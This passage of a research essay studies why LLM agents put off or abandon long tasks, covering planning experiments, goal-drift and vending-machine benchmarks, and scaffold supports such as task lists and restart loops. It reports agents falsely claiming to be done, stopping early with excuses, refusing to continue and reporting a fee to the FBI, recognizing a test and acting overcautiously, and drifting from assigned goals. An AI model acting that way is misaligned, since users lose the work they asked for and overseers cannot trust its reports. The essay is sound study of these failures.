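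Paglieri and colleagues' own training results show how much this preparation matters. They also used Llama-3.1-8B, which first imitated 1,024 Crafter games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then practised by reinforcement learning. The model that chose when to plan received a reward of 0.387 and generated only 1,714 tokens, while the model trained the same way without plans received 0.298. Without the imitation stage, the model that chose when to plan received only 0.210, less than the 0.274 received by the model that did not plan.

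Without training, models instructed to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never. The trained agent learned to plan less often, but it still changed its plans a great deal. Another language model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41% for a good reason, such as a monster appearing. The remaining 39% met neither description.

### Replanning after a failure

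An agent can also reconsider its plan only when something goes wrong, regardless of how much time has passed. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* on about 3,000 questions that agents had to answer from databases or Wikipedia. A typical question was whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One kind of agent planned all its searches in advance and replanned only if a search failed. The other chose each search after seeing the result of the previous one.

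Across four models, neither complete plans nor step-by-step planning was consistently more accurate, but complete plans usually needed far less text. On the largest set of database questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.4% with complete plans and 80.6% step by step, but the step-by-step agent read 2.7 times as much text because it reread its instructions and history before each search.

There were large exceptions in both directions. Qwen3-235B scored 61.5% step by step on the Wikipedia questions but 51.7% with complete plans. On one of the other database sets, Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% with complete plans and 69.1% step by step.

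Gemini's step-by-step agent often got stuck, making exactly the same search more than once on 45.5% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 5.9% for Gemini's agent with complete plans. When the researchers let the search tool read only its top result, so that more searches failed, the figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. In one run, the step-by-step agent searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the same search again.

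Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out all the remaining steps makes the model reason about how to reach the goal, while an agent that picks only the next action tends to retry its previous action. If so, making decisions more often does not guarantee more reconsideration, since the stuck agent could have changed course at every step but didn't.

These tasks suit complete plans unusually well because the databases do not change while the agent works and a failed search does no damage. One agent both planned further ahead and reconsidered less often, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

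### The price of a failed action

Failed actions can sometimes do harm. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail when they rely on guesses, in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. They use "commitment" to mean how far a plan depends on facts that the agent has not observed. Bratman uses it to mean keeping to a plan over time. The two senses are connected because an agent whose plan depends more on guesses will have to abandon it more often.

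In one task, the agent has to reach a coin in a building with nine rooms. It knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen, while an aggressive one guesses the layout and plans all the way to the coin. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received accurate statistics, for example that one room is west of another 83% of the time. DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each solved at least 99 of the 100 problems with every method in the table. The table gives averages across the three models.

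| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the statistics, the aggressive agent saves 1.8 calls but makes 1.5 more failed attempts, so it is the better choice only if a failed attempt is less harmful than about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, the limit is about 0.2 calls. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive plans for tasks such as browsing a familiar website, where the agent can undo a wrong click, and conservative plans for laboratory work. An agent that switched from aggressive to conservative plans after a set number of failures fell in between, averaging 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls with the statistics.

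The models also kept some guesses for too long. In another version of the task, the model wrote a formal description of the building and a separate program computed the route. Here the models treated the statistics almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes included a likely connection in its description after observing that the connection was not there. The pressure to keep to a plan that Bratman describes doesn't justify this, because the plan has an obvious problem.

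### What should reopen the migration

How fast the environment changes mattered a lot in Tileworld, but it explains little of the disagreement between the language-model studies, none of which varied it on its own. Frequent planning should have been most useful in Crafter, where the surroundings change most without the agent acting, since night falls and creatures attack. It wasn't, probably because the untrained model's plans were too unreliable to be worth replacing so often.

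For a coding agent with a migration to do, most of these considerations favour keeping the plan. The shop changes slowly, the agent estimates its own work poorly, and stopping after moving half the data creates a lot of extra work. The agent should reopen the decision if the user changes the requirements, if a step fails, or if an estimate changes by more than its usual error. It should not count the fact that today's workaround takes only an hour as a reason to reopen it, because it knew that when it made the plan.

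An agent that replans only after failures can still put off the migration indefinitely, because the delay doesn't make anything fail. If its first plan puts the migration after a list of workarounds that never runs out, every command succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider the plan. The agent therefore also needs a deadline for starting the migration, and a review if it misses that deadline. It could keep the deadline in its notes, but then it could also change the deadline, unless the scaffold enforces the plan.

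## What language-model agents do on long tasks

Researchers have run many experiments on the choices language models make and on how agents behave over hundreds of steps. Most of these researchers tested whether models have consistent preferences, keep to their goals or make money, rather than whether they procrastinate, so they rarely recorded what an agent meant to do later. Their results still help narrow down which theories of deferral could apply.

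### Loops in models' preferences

A model whose preferences form a loop could put off a task the way the self-torturer keeps advancing his dial. Researchers look for loops by asking a model to compare options two at a time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to the same question. Their choices among three answers formed a loop in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Choosing by coin toss would produce loops in at least a quarter of cases.

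More capable models seem to have fewer preference loops. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a loop in preferences among Quora questions. Position bias complicates this result, because a weak model may produce loops by favouring whichever option comes first, without having settled preferences. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60. The 13 models that passed the same filter on GDPval, a set of work tasks, showed no clear relation between capability and loops.

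A loop can also come from averaging. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model may answer from several different rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses one of three rankings at random:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Over many trials, the model prefers A to B two times out of three, B to C two times out of three, and C to A two times out of three. These averages form a loop even though no single ranking does. The self-torturer's loop produces deferral only if it persists. An agent that drew a new ranking each session would eventually draw one that put the database migration first, and would start it.

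None of these tests has the structure of Quinn's puzzle, in which neighbouring options hardly differ but the first and last differ enormously. A better test would use the shop's code and its thousand shortcuts. A researcher could ask a model to compare each state of the code with the next, and then the first with the last.

### Rewards now and rewards later

The evidence on discounting is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much models discount rewards at different delays. GPT-4o's discounting closely followed a hyperbolic curve. In larger models, hyperbolic curves fitted better and exponential curves fitted worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

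*Utility Engineering* interprets the hyperbolic discount curve as a sign that larger models care considerably about the long term. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the curve could also mean that these models will change their plans as dates approach. Measuring the curve at one moment can't show whether they will, because a model might keep the weight it gives each date fixed as time passes, and so keep its plans.

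Many models may have no stable discount function. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between less money soon and more money later. A sensible chooser should wait more often when waiting pays more, and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and neither did several of the versions that reason at length before answering.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. If a model's answers were consistent enough, the researchers converted them into an annual interest rate. This rate would be the same at every delay for a geometric discounter, but for a hyperbolic discounter with κ at 0.2 per year it would fall from 18% over one year to 14% over five. The researchers also tested whether models could apply an interest rate they were given,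 which helps distinguish an impatient model from one that gets the arithmetic wrong.

A model's explanation of its choices adds little evidence beyond the choices themselves. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. The three extra weeks reduced the value of the money by 15% to 20%. At that rate, a reward would lose at least 94% of its value in a year. The model linked its choice to hyperbolic discounting, but a single switching point is equally consistent with a constant discount rate. The model was probably repeating what people write about such experiments.

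Choices about money also involve no effort. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats this as an advantage because it separates preference from effort, attention and planning. It is a drawback for studying procrastination, because a model could be patient about money and still put off work.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested whether models would wait through a series of steps, rather than asking them about waiting. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, the agent either eats its marshmallow, which earns 1 and ends the game, or waits. If it waits to the end, it earns 2.

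Waiting is the right choice here, so an agent that eats early is impatient rather than procrastinating. The present bias that leads to procrastination could still be the cause, as it is for O'Donoghue and Rabin's moviegoer, who uses her coupon too soon.

Bogdanov and colleagues ran eight models a total of 84,540 times. About one agent in six ate early, and more than a third of those did so at the first step. Discounting could explain the first-step cases. An agent with β at 0.4 values the later reward at 0.8, which is less than the reward of 1 for eating immediately, so it doesn't wait.

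Discounting does not explain the others. With a fixed β, the comparison is the same at every step, so an agent that waits once should always wait. With geometric or hyperbolic weights, the larger reward becomes more attractive as it gets closer, so the agent has more reason to keep waiting. Yet most of the early eaters had waited at least once. Random variation could produce scattered cases, but Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small also had a second cluster of failures late in the game.

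In the first few steps, agents mostly gave craving as their reason, while in the last six about a fifth cited fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people write about waiting, and do not believe that the models tire. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents assigned the role of a child as for those assigned the role of an adult. Making agents question themselves before acting slightly raised the odds.

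The number of early endings varied widely by model. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 of the 13,780 classifiable early endings, and GPT-4o mini for 15. All eight models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

### Shares left unsold

Studies of goal drift use tasks closer to ordinary work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and ran each test with 20 random seeds. In one version, the agent's main goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but it was instructed to pursue profit first. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to invest new money in low-emission companies and sell the high-emission shares it had bought.

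The researchers scored wrong investments separately from failures to sell, and the failures to sell were consistently worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money almost perfectly but kept more of its old shares the longer the profit phase had lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments in 240 runs and left few shares unsold even after a 64-step profit phase.

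*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and ten seeds per test. News and messages from stakeholders urged the agent to abandon its goal, but every model except GPT-4o mini resisted over 30 steps. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently corrected it.

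Menon and colleagues then combined this handover with a change of goal, in which the agent had to reduce emissions first and return to profit later. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the 32-step emissions phase and the next ten steps, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money for profit, but did not sell the environmental shares.

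Menon and colleagues call this a form of goal drift, but it resembles deferral more closely. The agents kept the goal, since they stated it correctly and followed it when investing new money. They could have sold the old shares at any step, and their instructions said that the budget included them. However, there is no sign that the agents had decided to sell later, and they may have overlooked the old shares.

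Present bias is an unlikely cause. Selling shares takes a single command, just like buying them, so an agent saves no effort by waiting.

Some of the unsold shares have other explanations. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run to state its goal. In the version that combined a change of goal with pressure from stakeholders, GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal in most runs. An agent that now believes its job is to make a profit has no reason to sell profitable shares, so this is real goal drift. GPT-5-mini seems to have been unsure whether its instructions covered existing shares. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, it met its goal consistently when the instructions mentioned those shares and fell short when they did not.

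### Good starts and early traps

Agents can also neglect a goal after pursuing it successfully. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four simple balancing tasks of 100 steps each, with ten runs per model. One task was to keep two randomly fluctuating quantities near a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this for 41 steps, then kept adding to a quantity that was already above the target and finished 227 too high. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts and finished almost 11,000 too high. Both models did well when they had only one quantity to balance.

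In another task, the agent divided ten units between two stocks at every step. Each stock had diminishing returns, and the agent lost points if the two became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced them by the seventh step, then put all ten units into the first stock from the eleventh step to the end. By the last step, those ten units earned a reward of just under 1, when they would have earned more than 6 in the second stock. The penalty for imbalance at that point was 460.

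Haiku's neglect of the second stock is better described as one goal crowding out another than as procrastination, because there is no sign in the run that Haiku intended to return to it. Adding a reminder about balance to the instructions improved the results but didn't eliminate the problem.

An agent can also go wrong at the first step because it judges each action by how good it looks at the moment. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. Some links were traps that looked best at first but led away from the answer. An agent that always followed the best-looking link took the trap at the start 55.6% of the time and recovered from its first error in only 5.4% of cases.

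FLARE, the researchers' agent that simulates three steps ahead, took the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered in 29.7% of cases. Keeping several routes open without looking ahead did not help, and agents that did this took the trap even more often. The first choice largely decided the outcome. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced the agent into the trap.

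Looking ahead could partly make up for a smaller model. On one set of questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE scored 85.6%, while GPT-4o reasoning step by step scored 78.3%.

This is short-sightedness rather than procrastination, because the agent doesn't plan to take the better link later. It could still leave the database migration undone, since a workaround always looks like a good next step.

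In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to separate two causes of goal drift in an agent that plays puzzle games. In commitment drift, the agent's intention is missing from the text it works from. In binding drift, the intention is there but the agent attaches it to the wrong object. A program outside the model stored the agent's current plan. The agent's abandonment score was 0 with this store and 1, the maximum, without it, while binding errors stayed at 0.

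These scores come from three runs per condition on one game, and Arjmandi could not score one of the runs that lacked the store. The agent did not complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs, valid or invalid, so the stored plan did not help it win.

"Abandonment" is also a misleading name for this result, because the agent in the runs without a store never saw the plan it was said to abandon. A hidden program worked out which plan the full system would have made, and Arjmandi compared the agent's actions with that plan. The experiment still suggests that an agent follows a plan much more reliably when ordinary code keeps showing it the plan.

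### Running a vending business

Business simulations last much longer, and one contains the behaviour that looks most like deferral. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but the model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

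Many runs failed after a small misunderstanding. The agent would try to restock the machine on the morning of a delivery, before the goods had arrived, and then treat the resulting error as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to continue. It abandoned the task because of a false belief, even though it had most of its money left and could have recovered by checking the stock later.

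In another run, o3-mini repeatedly announced that it would move to the next day, but nothing happened for about 1,300 messages because it was typing the command as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. This error, rather than a choice to wait, caused the delay, although the messages look like procrastination.

The closest case to deferral was a variation in which GPT-4o mini paid no daily fee. Sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell. This fits Akerlof's rule that delay is more tempting when it costs less. The agent still lost something by waiting, because it used up messages without selling anything. But the result comes from five runs of a small model, and only the agent's plans could show whether it still meant to restock the machine.

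Those scores are out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports six runs per model, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Averages this high suggest that complete breakdowns have become less common, but a bank balance cannot show whether an agent put anything off.

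A low balance can result from excessive caution, with no sign of delay. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognized the test, remembered details from the original paper, and suspected that suppliers and complaints were traps. It placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices.

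*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of late-2026 models. In its simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, ordering goods for a shared warehouse and paying 35 yuan for each visit to restock a machine. The researchers ran each of five models three times and compared them with a simple program that follows fixed inventory rules.

| Agent | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Machine-days with empty shelves, where reported |
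|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | |
| Fixed rules | 211 | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 25.21% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | |

DeepSeek's machines stood empty 1.67% of the time, or three days each, which is how long the first delivery takes. Claude's stood empty for about 45 days each. Claude and Kimi persistently left machines empty even when the warehouse held suitable products. This could be deferral, because the agents lost sales by waiting and could have sent someone to restock on any working day.

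Moderate present bias would not explain it, though. By Akerlof's rule, an agent with a β of 0.8 would put off a 35-yuan visit only if each day of delay cost it less than 7 yuan. Claude's machines earned an average of about 17 yuan a day after all costs, even counting the days when they were empty. Claude may instead have lost track of which machines needed stock, or tried too hard to save on visits.

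DeepSeek made the opposite mistake by restocking one machine on consecutive days, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan between the visits. Kimi once tried to send out 49 batches of products without enough stock in the warehouse, then ended the day to wait for a delivery. Waiting was reasonable, but Kimi should have checked the stock first.

The agents also did not clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Part of the slowdown came from growing costs for storage and visits, and conditions also changed, so it does not show that the agents were putting off more work.

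On office work, current models seem more likely to stop too soon than to procrastinate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. An agent that presents an inadequate first attempt as finished has not postponed the work, so this is closer to premature completion.

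### Four rival explanations

An agent might leave a job undone because the instruction or an important fact has dropped out of its context window. This cannot explain the failures in *BioBlue*, where the agents could see the whole history and had plenty of room left in their context windows. To test whether distance from the instructions was enough to cause drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase of a run with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift scores fell.

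The evidence from Vending-Bench is less clear. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. They conclude that growing input length does not explain the failures by itself. But once the memory was full, the agent lost its oldest messages as new ones arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, so it could have failed because it had lost something it needed. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory would typically have filled, so lost messages probably didn't cause its failure.

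**Imitation of earlier text.** Language models learn to continue patterns, so an agent may repeat what it has been doing even after the situation changes. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and found that drift increased with the number of these replies. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. The drift that newer models picked up from GPT-4o mini also suggests imitation, although Menon and colleagues found that the effect varied greatly between the investment fund and a simulated emergency room.

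Late-2026 models also repeat themselves. In AutoVend, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of those products had stopped selling. It ordered 80 more units of one such product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the mistake, and made the same mistake five days later.

Agents could also procrastinate by imitating their own earlier notes. If an agent's notes say "migrate next session" three times, the easiest continuation is to write it a fourth time, even if the agent still has the goal, the opportunity to act and evidence that waiting is harmful. One accidental delay could therefore lead to many more.

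An agent that plans poorly may not see that a small delay now leads to a large loss later. Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation for short-sighted first steps, since most of them disappeared when the agent looked ahead. Weak planning also fits the AutoVend results, where four of the five models earned less than a program with fixed rules. A procrastinator, by contrast, has enough information to recognize the better plan but does not carry it out.

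If training rewards ending a task quickly, an agent may learn to do the minimum and finish. This would fit the reliance on first attempts that Hong describes and Anthropic's reports of agents that wrap up their work early. None of the experiments above varied how a model was trained, so they cannot test this explanation directly. A general tendency to stop is also hard to reconcile with the agents in ImpasseBench that used up their whole budget when they should have asked for help.

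### Evidence that would single out procrastination

A researcher could take an agent that repeatedly postpones the database migration and test these explanations by changing one thing about the migration at a time.

| Change to the test | If the agent is procrastinating | If the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold repeats the instruction and the relevant facts at every session | It still postpones | It starts, because it had lost context |
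| A neutral summary replaces the record of earlier workarounds | It still postpones | It starts, because it had been imitating the record |
| The scaffold shows the total hours for each possible starting date | It still postpones | It starts, because it had failed to work out the consequences |
| The scaffold tells the agent to carry on whenever it tries to stop | It finds another small job | It starts more often, because it had only wanted to finish |

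The changes would not separate the explanations perfectly. For example, a neutral summary might also make an agent forget that it had promised to start. And if imitation sustains an agent's procrastination, removing the record would end it.

The researcher would also need evidence that the agent kept the goal and changed its mind about when to act. At the first session, the agent could choose a starting date and give its reasons. If it picks the third session, the researcher should save the state of the project when that session begins and run the session many times from there. Some agents will start in only some of the runs, because models choose partly at random. In most runs, a procrastinator would postpone the migration to a later session, although it had learned nothing new since choosing the date.

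None of the experiments above recorded all of this. There is good evidence that the agents with unsold shares kept their goal, but not that they planned to sell. The agents with empty vending machines had an opportunity to act, and delay had a cost, but again there is no evidence of a plan. Researchers could look for plans in the existing records. An agent that wrote "sell the remaining shares next quarter" in ten successive quarters, and sold none, would be a much stronger case of procrastination than one that never mentioned the shares.

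New experiments are harder to interpret if models can recognize tests. If Fable 5.2 treats a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, it may also detect that it is being tested on whether it starts work on time. Studying records of ordinary work would partly avoid this problem. A researcher could search coding agents' to-do lists for tasks carried over between sessions, then check whether the agent had the access, time and information to do them.

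## Commitment devices in agent scaffolds

Developers can act against deferral before they know its exact cause, because they control the software around the agent. Heath and Anderson argue that people depend on similar help. In their view, someone who looks strong-willed has usually arranged her life so that she seldom needs willpower, and much of her self-control lies in her surroundings and in other people.

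Heath and Anderson point to college students, who in their first two years have far more trouble with procrastination than the general public. How much a student procrastinates at college barely predicts her work habits elsewhere, which would be odd if procrastination were mainly a fixed trait. Their explanation is that many students have just left home and lost the routines, the familiar desk and the parents that used to keep them working.

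One classification divides physical supports into triggers, chutes and ladders. A trigger is a cue that starts a routine, such as running shoes placed in front of the coffee maker. A chute makes the intended action easier, as when a runner lays out her clothes the night before. A ladder makes a distraction harder to reach, like a program that blocks the web for set hours.

The database migration shows how these supports differ. By Akerlof's rule, an agent with a β of 0.8 delays the ten-hour migration whenever the workaround takes less than two hours. A chute could be a script that does most of the copying and shortens the migration to four hours, which is short enough for the agent to start at once. A ladder could be a rule that every workaround needs its own tests, which take another 90 minutes. This lengthens the one-hour workaround to 2.5 hours, above the two-hour threshold, so the agent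 also starts. A trigger, such as a reminder at the start of each session, changes the length of neither task and helps only an agent that had forgotten the migration.

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that prevents or penalizes a later change of plan. Heath and Anderson give the classic example of Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he told them afterwards. Agent scaffolds contain a few commitment devices and many weaker supports.

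### If-then plans

Wieber and Gollwitzer study if-then plans, which take one sentence to set up. Such a plan adds a specific situation and response to an ordinary goal. For example, a student who intends to finish an essay decides that if she turns on her computer, she will first work on the essay for 20 minutes. She then notices the situation more easily and responds without making a new decision, which gives her less opportunity to postpone the work.

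Wieber and Gollwitzer cite an analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which planning when, where and how to act had a medium-to-large effect beyond that of the intention alone. In one study, people agreed to write an essay about their Christmas Eve by 26 December, and 71% of those who also made such a plan sent it in, compared with 32% of the others. In another study, everyone planned to do arithmetic exercises on Wednesdays at 8:30. Participants who phrased this as an if-then plan missed the starting time by an average of 1.5 hours, compared with eight hours for those who wrote it as a plain statement.

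If-then plans work only when people are committed to the goal and confident that they can do what is needed. The planned response also depends on the goal being active, so people don't carry out a plan that no longer serves a purpose.

A scaffold can carry out an if-then rule in code, for example by opening the migration at the start of every session before it shows the agent any feature request. The code will do this even after the user has cancelled the migration, unless the developer has coded that exception. A rule that is only in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the model still has to choose to follow it. Studies of if-then rules in people give no reason to expect that an instruction will produce an automatic response in a model.

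### Task lists with pass and fail marks

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a large web application over many sessions. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving the next session with an undocumented, half-built feature. Later in a project, it would begin a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the whole job done.

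To prevent this, Anthropic had the first session write a list of everything the application needed. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, the list contained more than 200 features, each with testing steps and initially marked as failing. Each later session chose the most important failing feature and worked only on that. It could change the feature's mark but not its description, and the instructions called it unacceptable to delete or edit a test. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

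The feature list makes it harder for an agent to mistake progress for completion, because an agent that sees 60 features passing also sees 140 failing. Working on one feature at a time limits the switching between projects that can delay an agent with noisy estimates. For a vague goal such as maintainable code, the list can include a fixed limit.

A task list does not determine when the agent will start any particular item. If a migration is one of 200 items and the agent always picks an easier one, it will start the migration only after finishing the other 199. If the user adds a feature every session, the agent may never start the migration. Requiring the agent to take the most important item first prevents this only if someone other than the agent sets the order.

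The marks are also only as reliable as Claude's testing. Claude tended to mark features as passing after checking the code or sending the server a few requests, and could miss that a feature did not work for a user. It did much better when Anthropic gave it tools for operating the application in a browser and told it to test as a person would. It still missed some faults, partly because it could not see the browser's pop-up alerts. Anthropic does not report success rates with and without the list, so it is unknown how much the list helps.

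### Files handed from one session to the next

In the same system, each session began by reading a log of earlier work and the code's change history, then checked that the application still ran before adding anything. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar log from a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 spent several days writing a program that models the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma recommends that the log record failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again.

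With a progress file, an agent forgets much less between sessions. It can also continue the existing plan instead of making a new one, and finish work that it might otherwise abandon. However, the agent can rely on the file too much. Push to Prod's *My AI agent didn't do anything*, a developer's account, describes an agent that resumed a failed run and accepted a half-finished checklist, although none of the work had been saved. The developer now makes the agent compare the checklist with the code before it continues.

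A progress file can keep an agent procrastinating if the agent imitates its own earlier postponements. A count of delays would help only if the agent could not change it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log that could be used to keep such a count. The log is stored outside the context window, the scaffold only adds to it, and the agent can reread any part.

Better memory will not help every agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses work together, reviewed 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness and concluded that the agent mainly lacked a reliable way to check whether it had finished. The agent had lost very little context, because the harness had to compress it in only one of the benchmark's 63 tasks.

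### Early wrap-up near the context limit

An agent may also stop because it expects to run out of context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic's engineers called this behaviour "context anxiety", though they had not shown that the model felt anything. It is abandonment or premature completion rather than procrastination, since the agent was not planning to do the rest later.

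Anthropic's scaffold could already replace the older part of a conversation with a summary, but the same agent carried on with the shortened history and could still wrap up early. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) explains that its engineers therefore added context resets. The scaffold cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they made the system slower and more complicated, used more text, and worked only if the file contained everything the next agent needed.

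When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the early wrap-up largely disappeared. Its engineers dropped the resets, which Anthropic called "dead weight". One session could then run through the whole build, with automatic summaries to save space. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In both accounts, Anthropic built the resets to compensate for one model's weakness and soon no longer needed them.

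### Budgets and deadlines

Deadlines affect people partly because someone else is waiting. Heath and Anderson observe that a deadline often works even when everyone knows it is artificial and nothing bad will happen if they miss it. There is no reason to assume an agent will respond to such a deadline, so the scaffold may have to enforce it by refusing other work or alerting the user.

A final deadline makes the horizon finite but doesn't remove present bias, so a naive agent will still wait until the last possible session. Intermediate deadlines can help more, because removing an option can benefit a present-biased agent.

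A budget limits how much an agent can waste, but it can also end useful work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on long command-line tasks that averaged 89 minutes per run. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of them, and the average was 6.4%. Many agents ran out of time after partial progress, while others stopped voluntarily because they had not checked their work properly. More time might help the first group but not the second. An agent aware of a limit may also stop well before reaching it, as Sonnet 4.5's early wrap-up suggests.

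### Loops that restart an agent

Mishra-Sharma reports behavior very close to everyday procrastination. Agents working on long, multi-part tasks sometimes found an excuse to stop, such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?", although the time of day made no difference to the work. The agents still appeared to have the goal and proposed returning to it later, as in deferral. They may also have been imitating how colleagues write at the end of a day.

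The usual remedy is a Ralph loop, in which the software sends the agent back to the task whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it is really done. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the loop repeats until the agent writes "DONE" to confirm that its program is accurate to 0.1%, up to a maximum of 20 times. The program eventually came within 1% of an established one on its main outputs, though it was not accurate enough in every case.

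Prabaker and Wilson distinguish two versions. One starts a fresh session for each task, which also removes earlier text that the agent might imitate. The other keeps the same session and intercepts the agent's attempt to stop. Both repeat the instruction, so they can help an agent that has lost track of it.

A restart loop prevents an agent from avoiding a hard task by stopping, but not from avoiding it by doing other work. An agent that keeps writing workarounds instead of doing a migration never tries to stop, so the loop never sends it back to the migration.

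Some agents also stop because they do not know how to proceed. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle patients' cases in simulated worlds. Most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped, including all 87 by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents failed mainly because they did not find a workable series of steps. Two models were also tested with a plan provided, and they could usually carry it out. A restart loop would not address this cause of failure, because it would give agents more attempts but no plan.

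### A separate evaluator

The loop's other weakness is that the agent judges its own work. In *BABA-Bench*, 32% of 717 clear claims of completion came from runs that had not met every requirement.

Agents can misjudge their work even when they test it. In three of the failures that *Finding the Right Fit* reviewed, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its work, such as a fault in its own test, and stopped. Each time, the final grader failed the agent on the item it had dismissed. The agents never saw the grader's criteria and had to make up their own.

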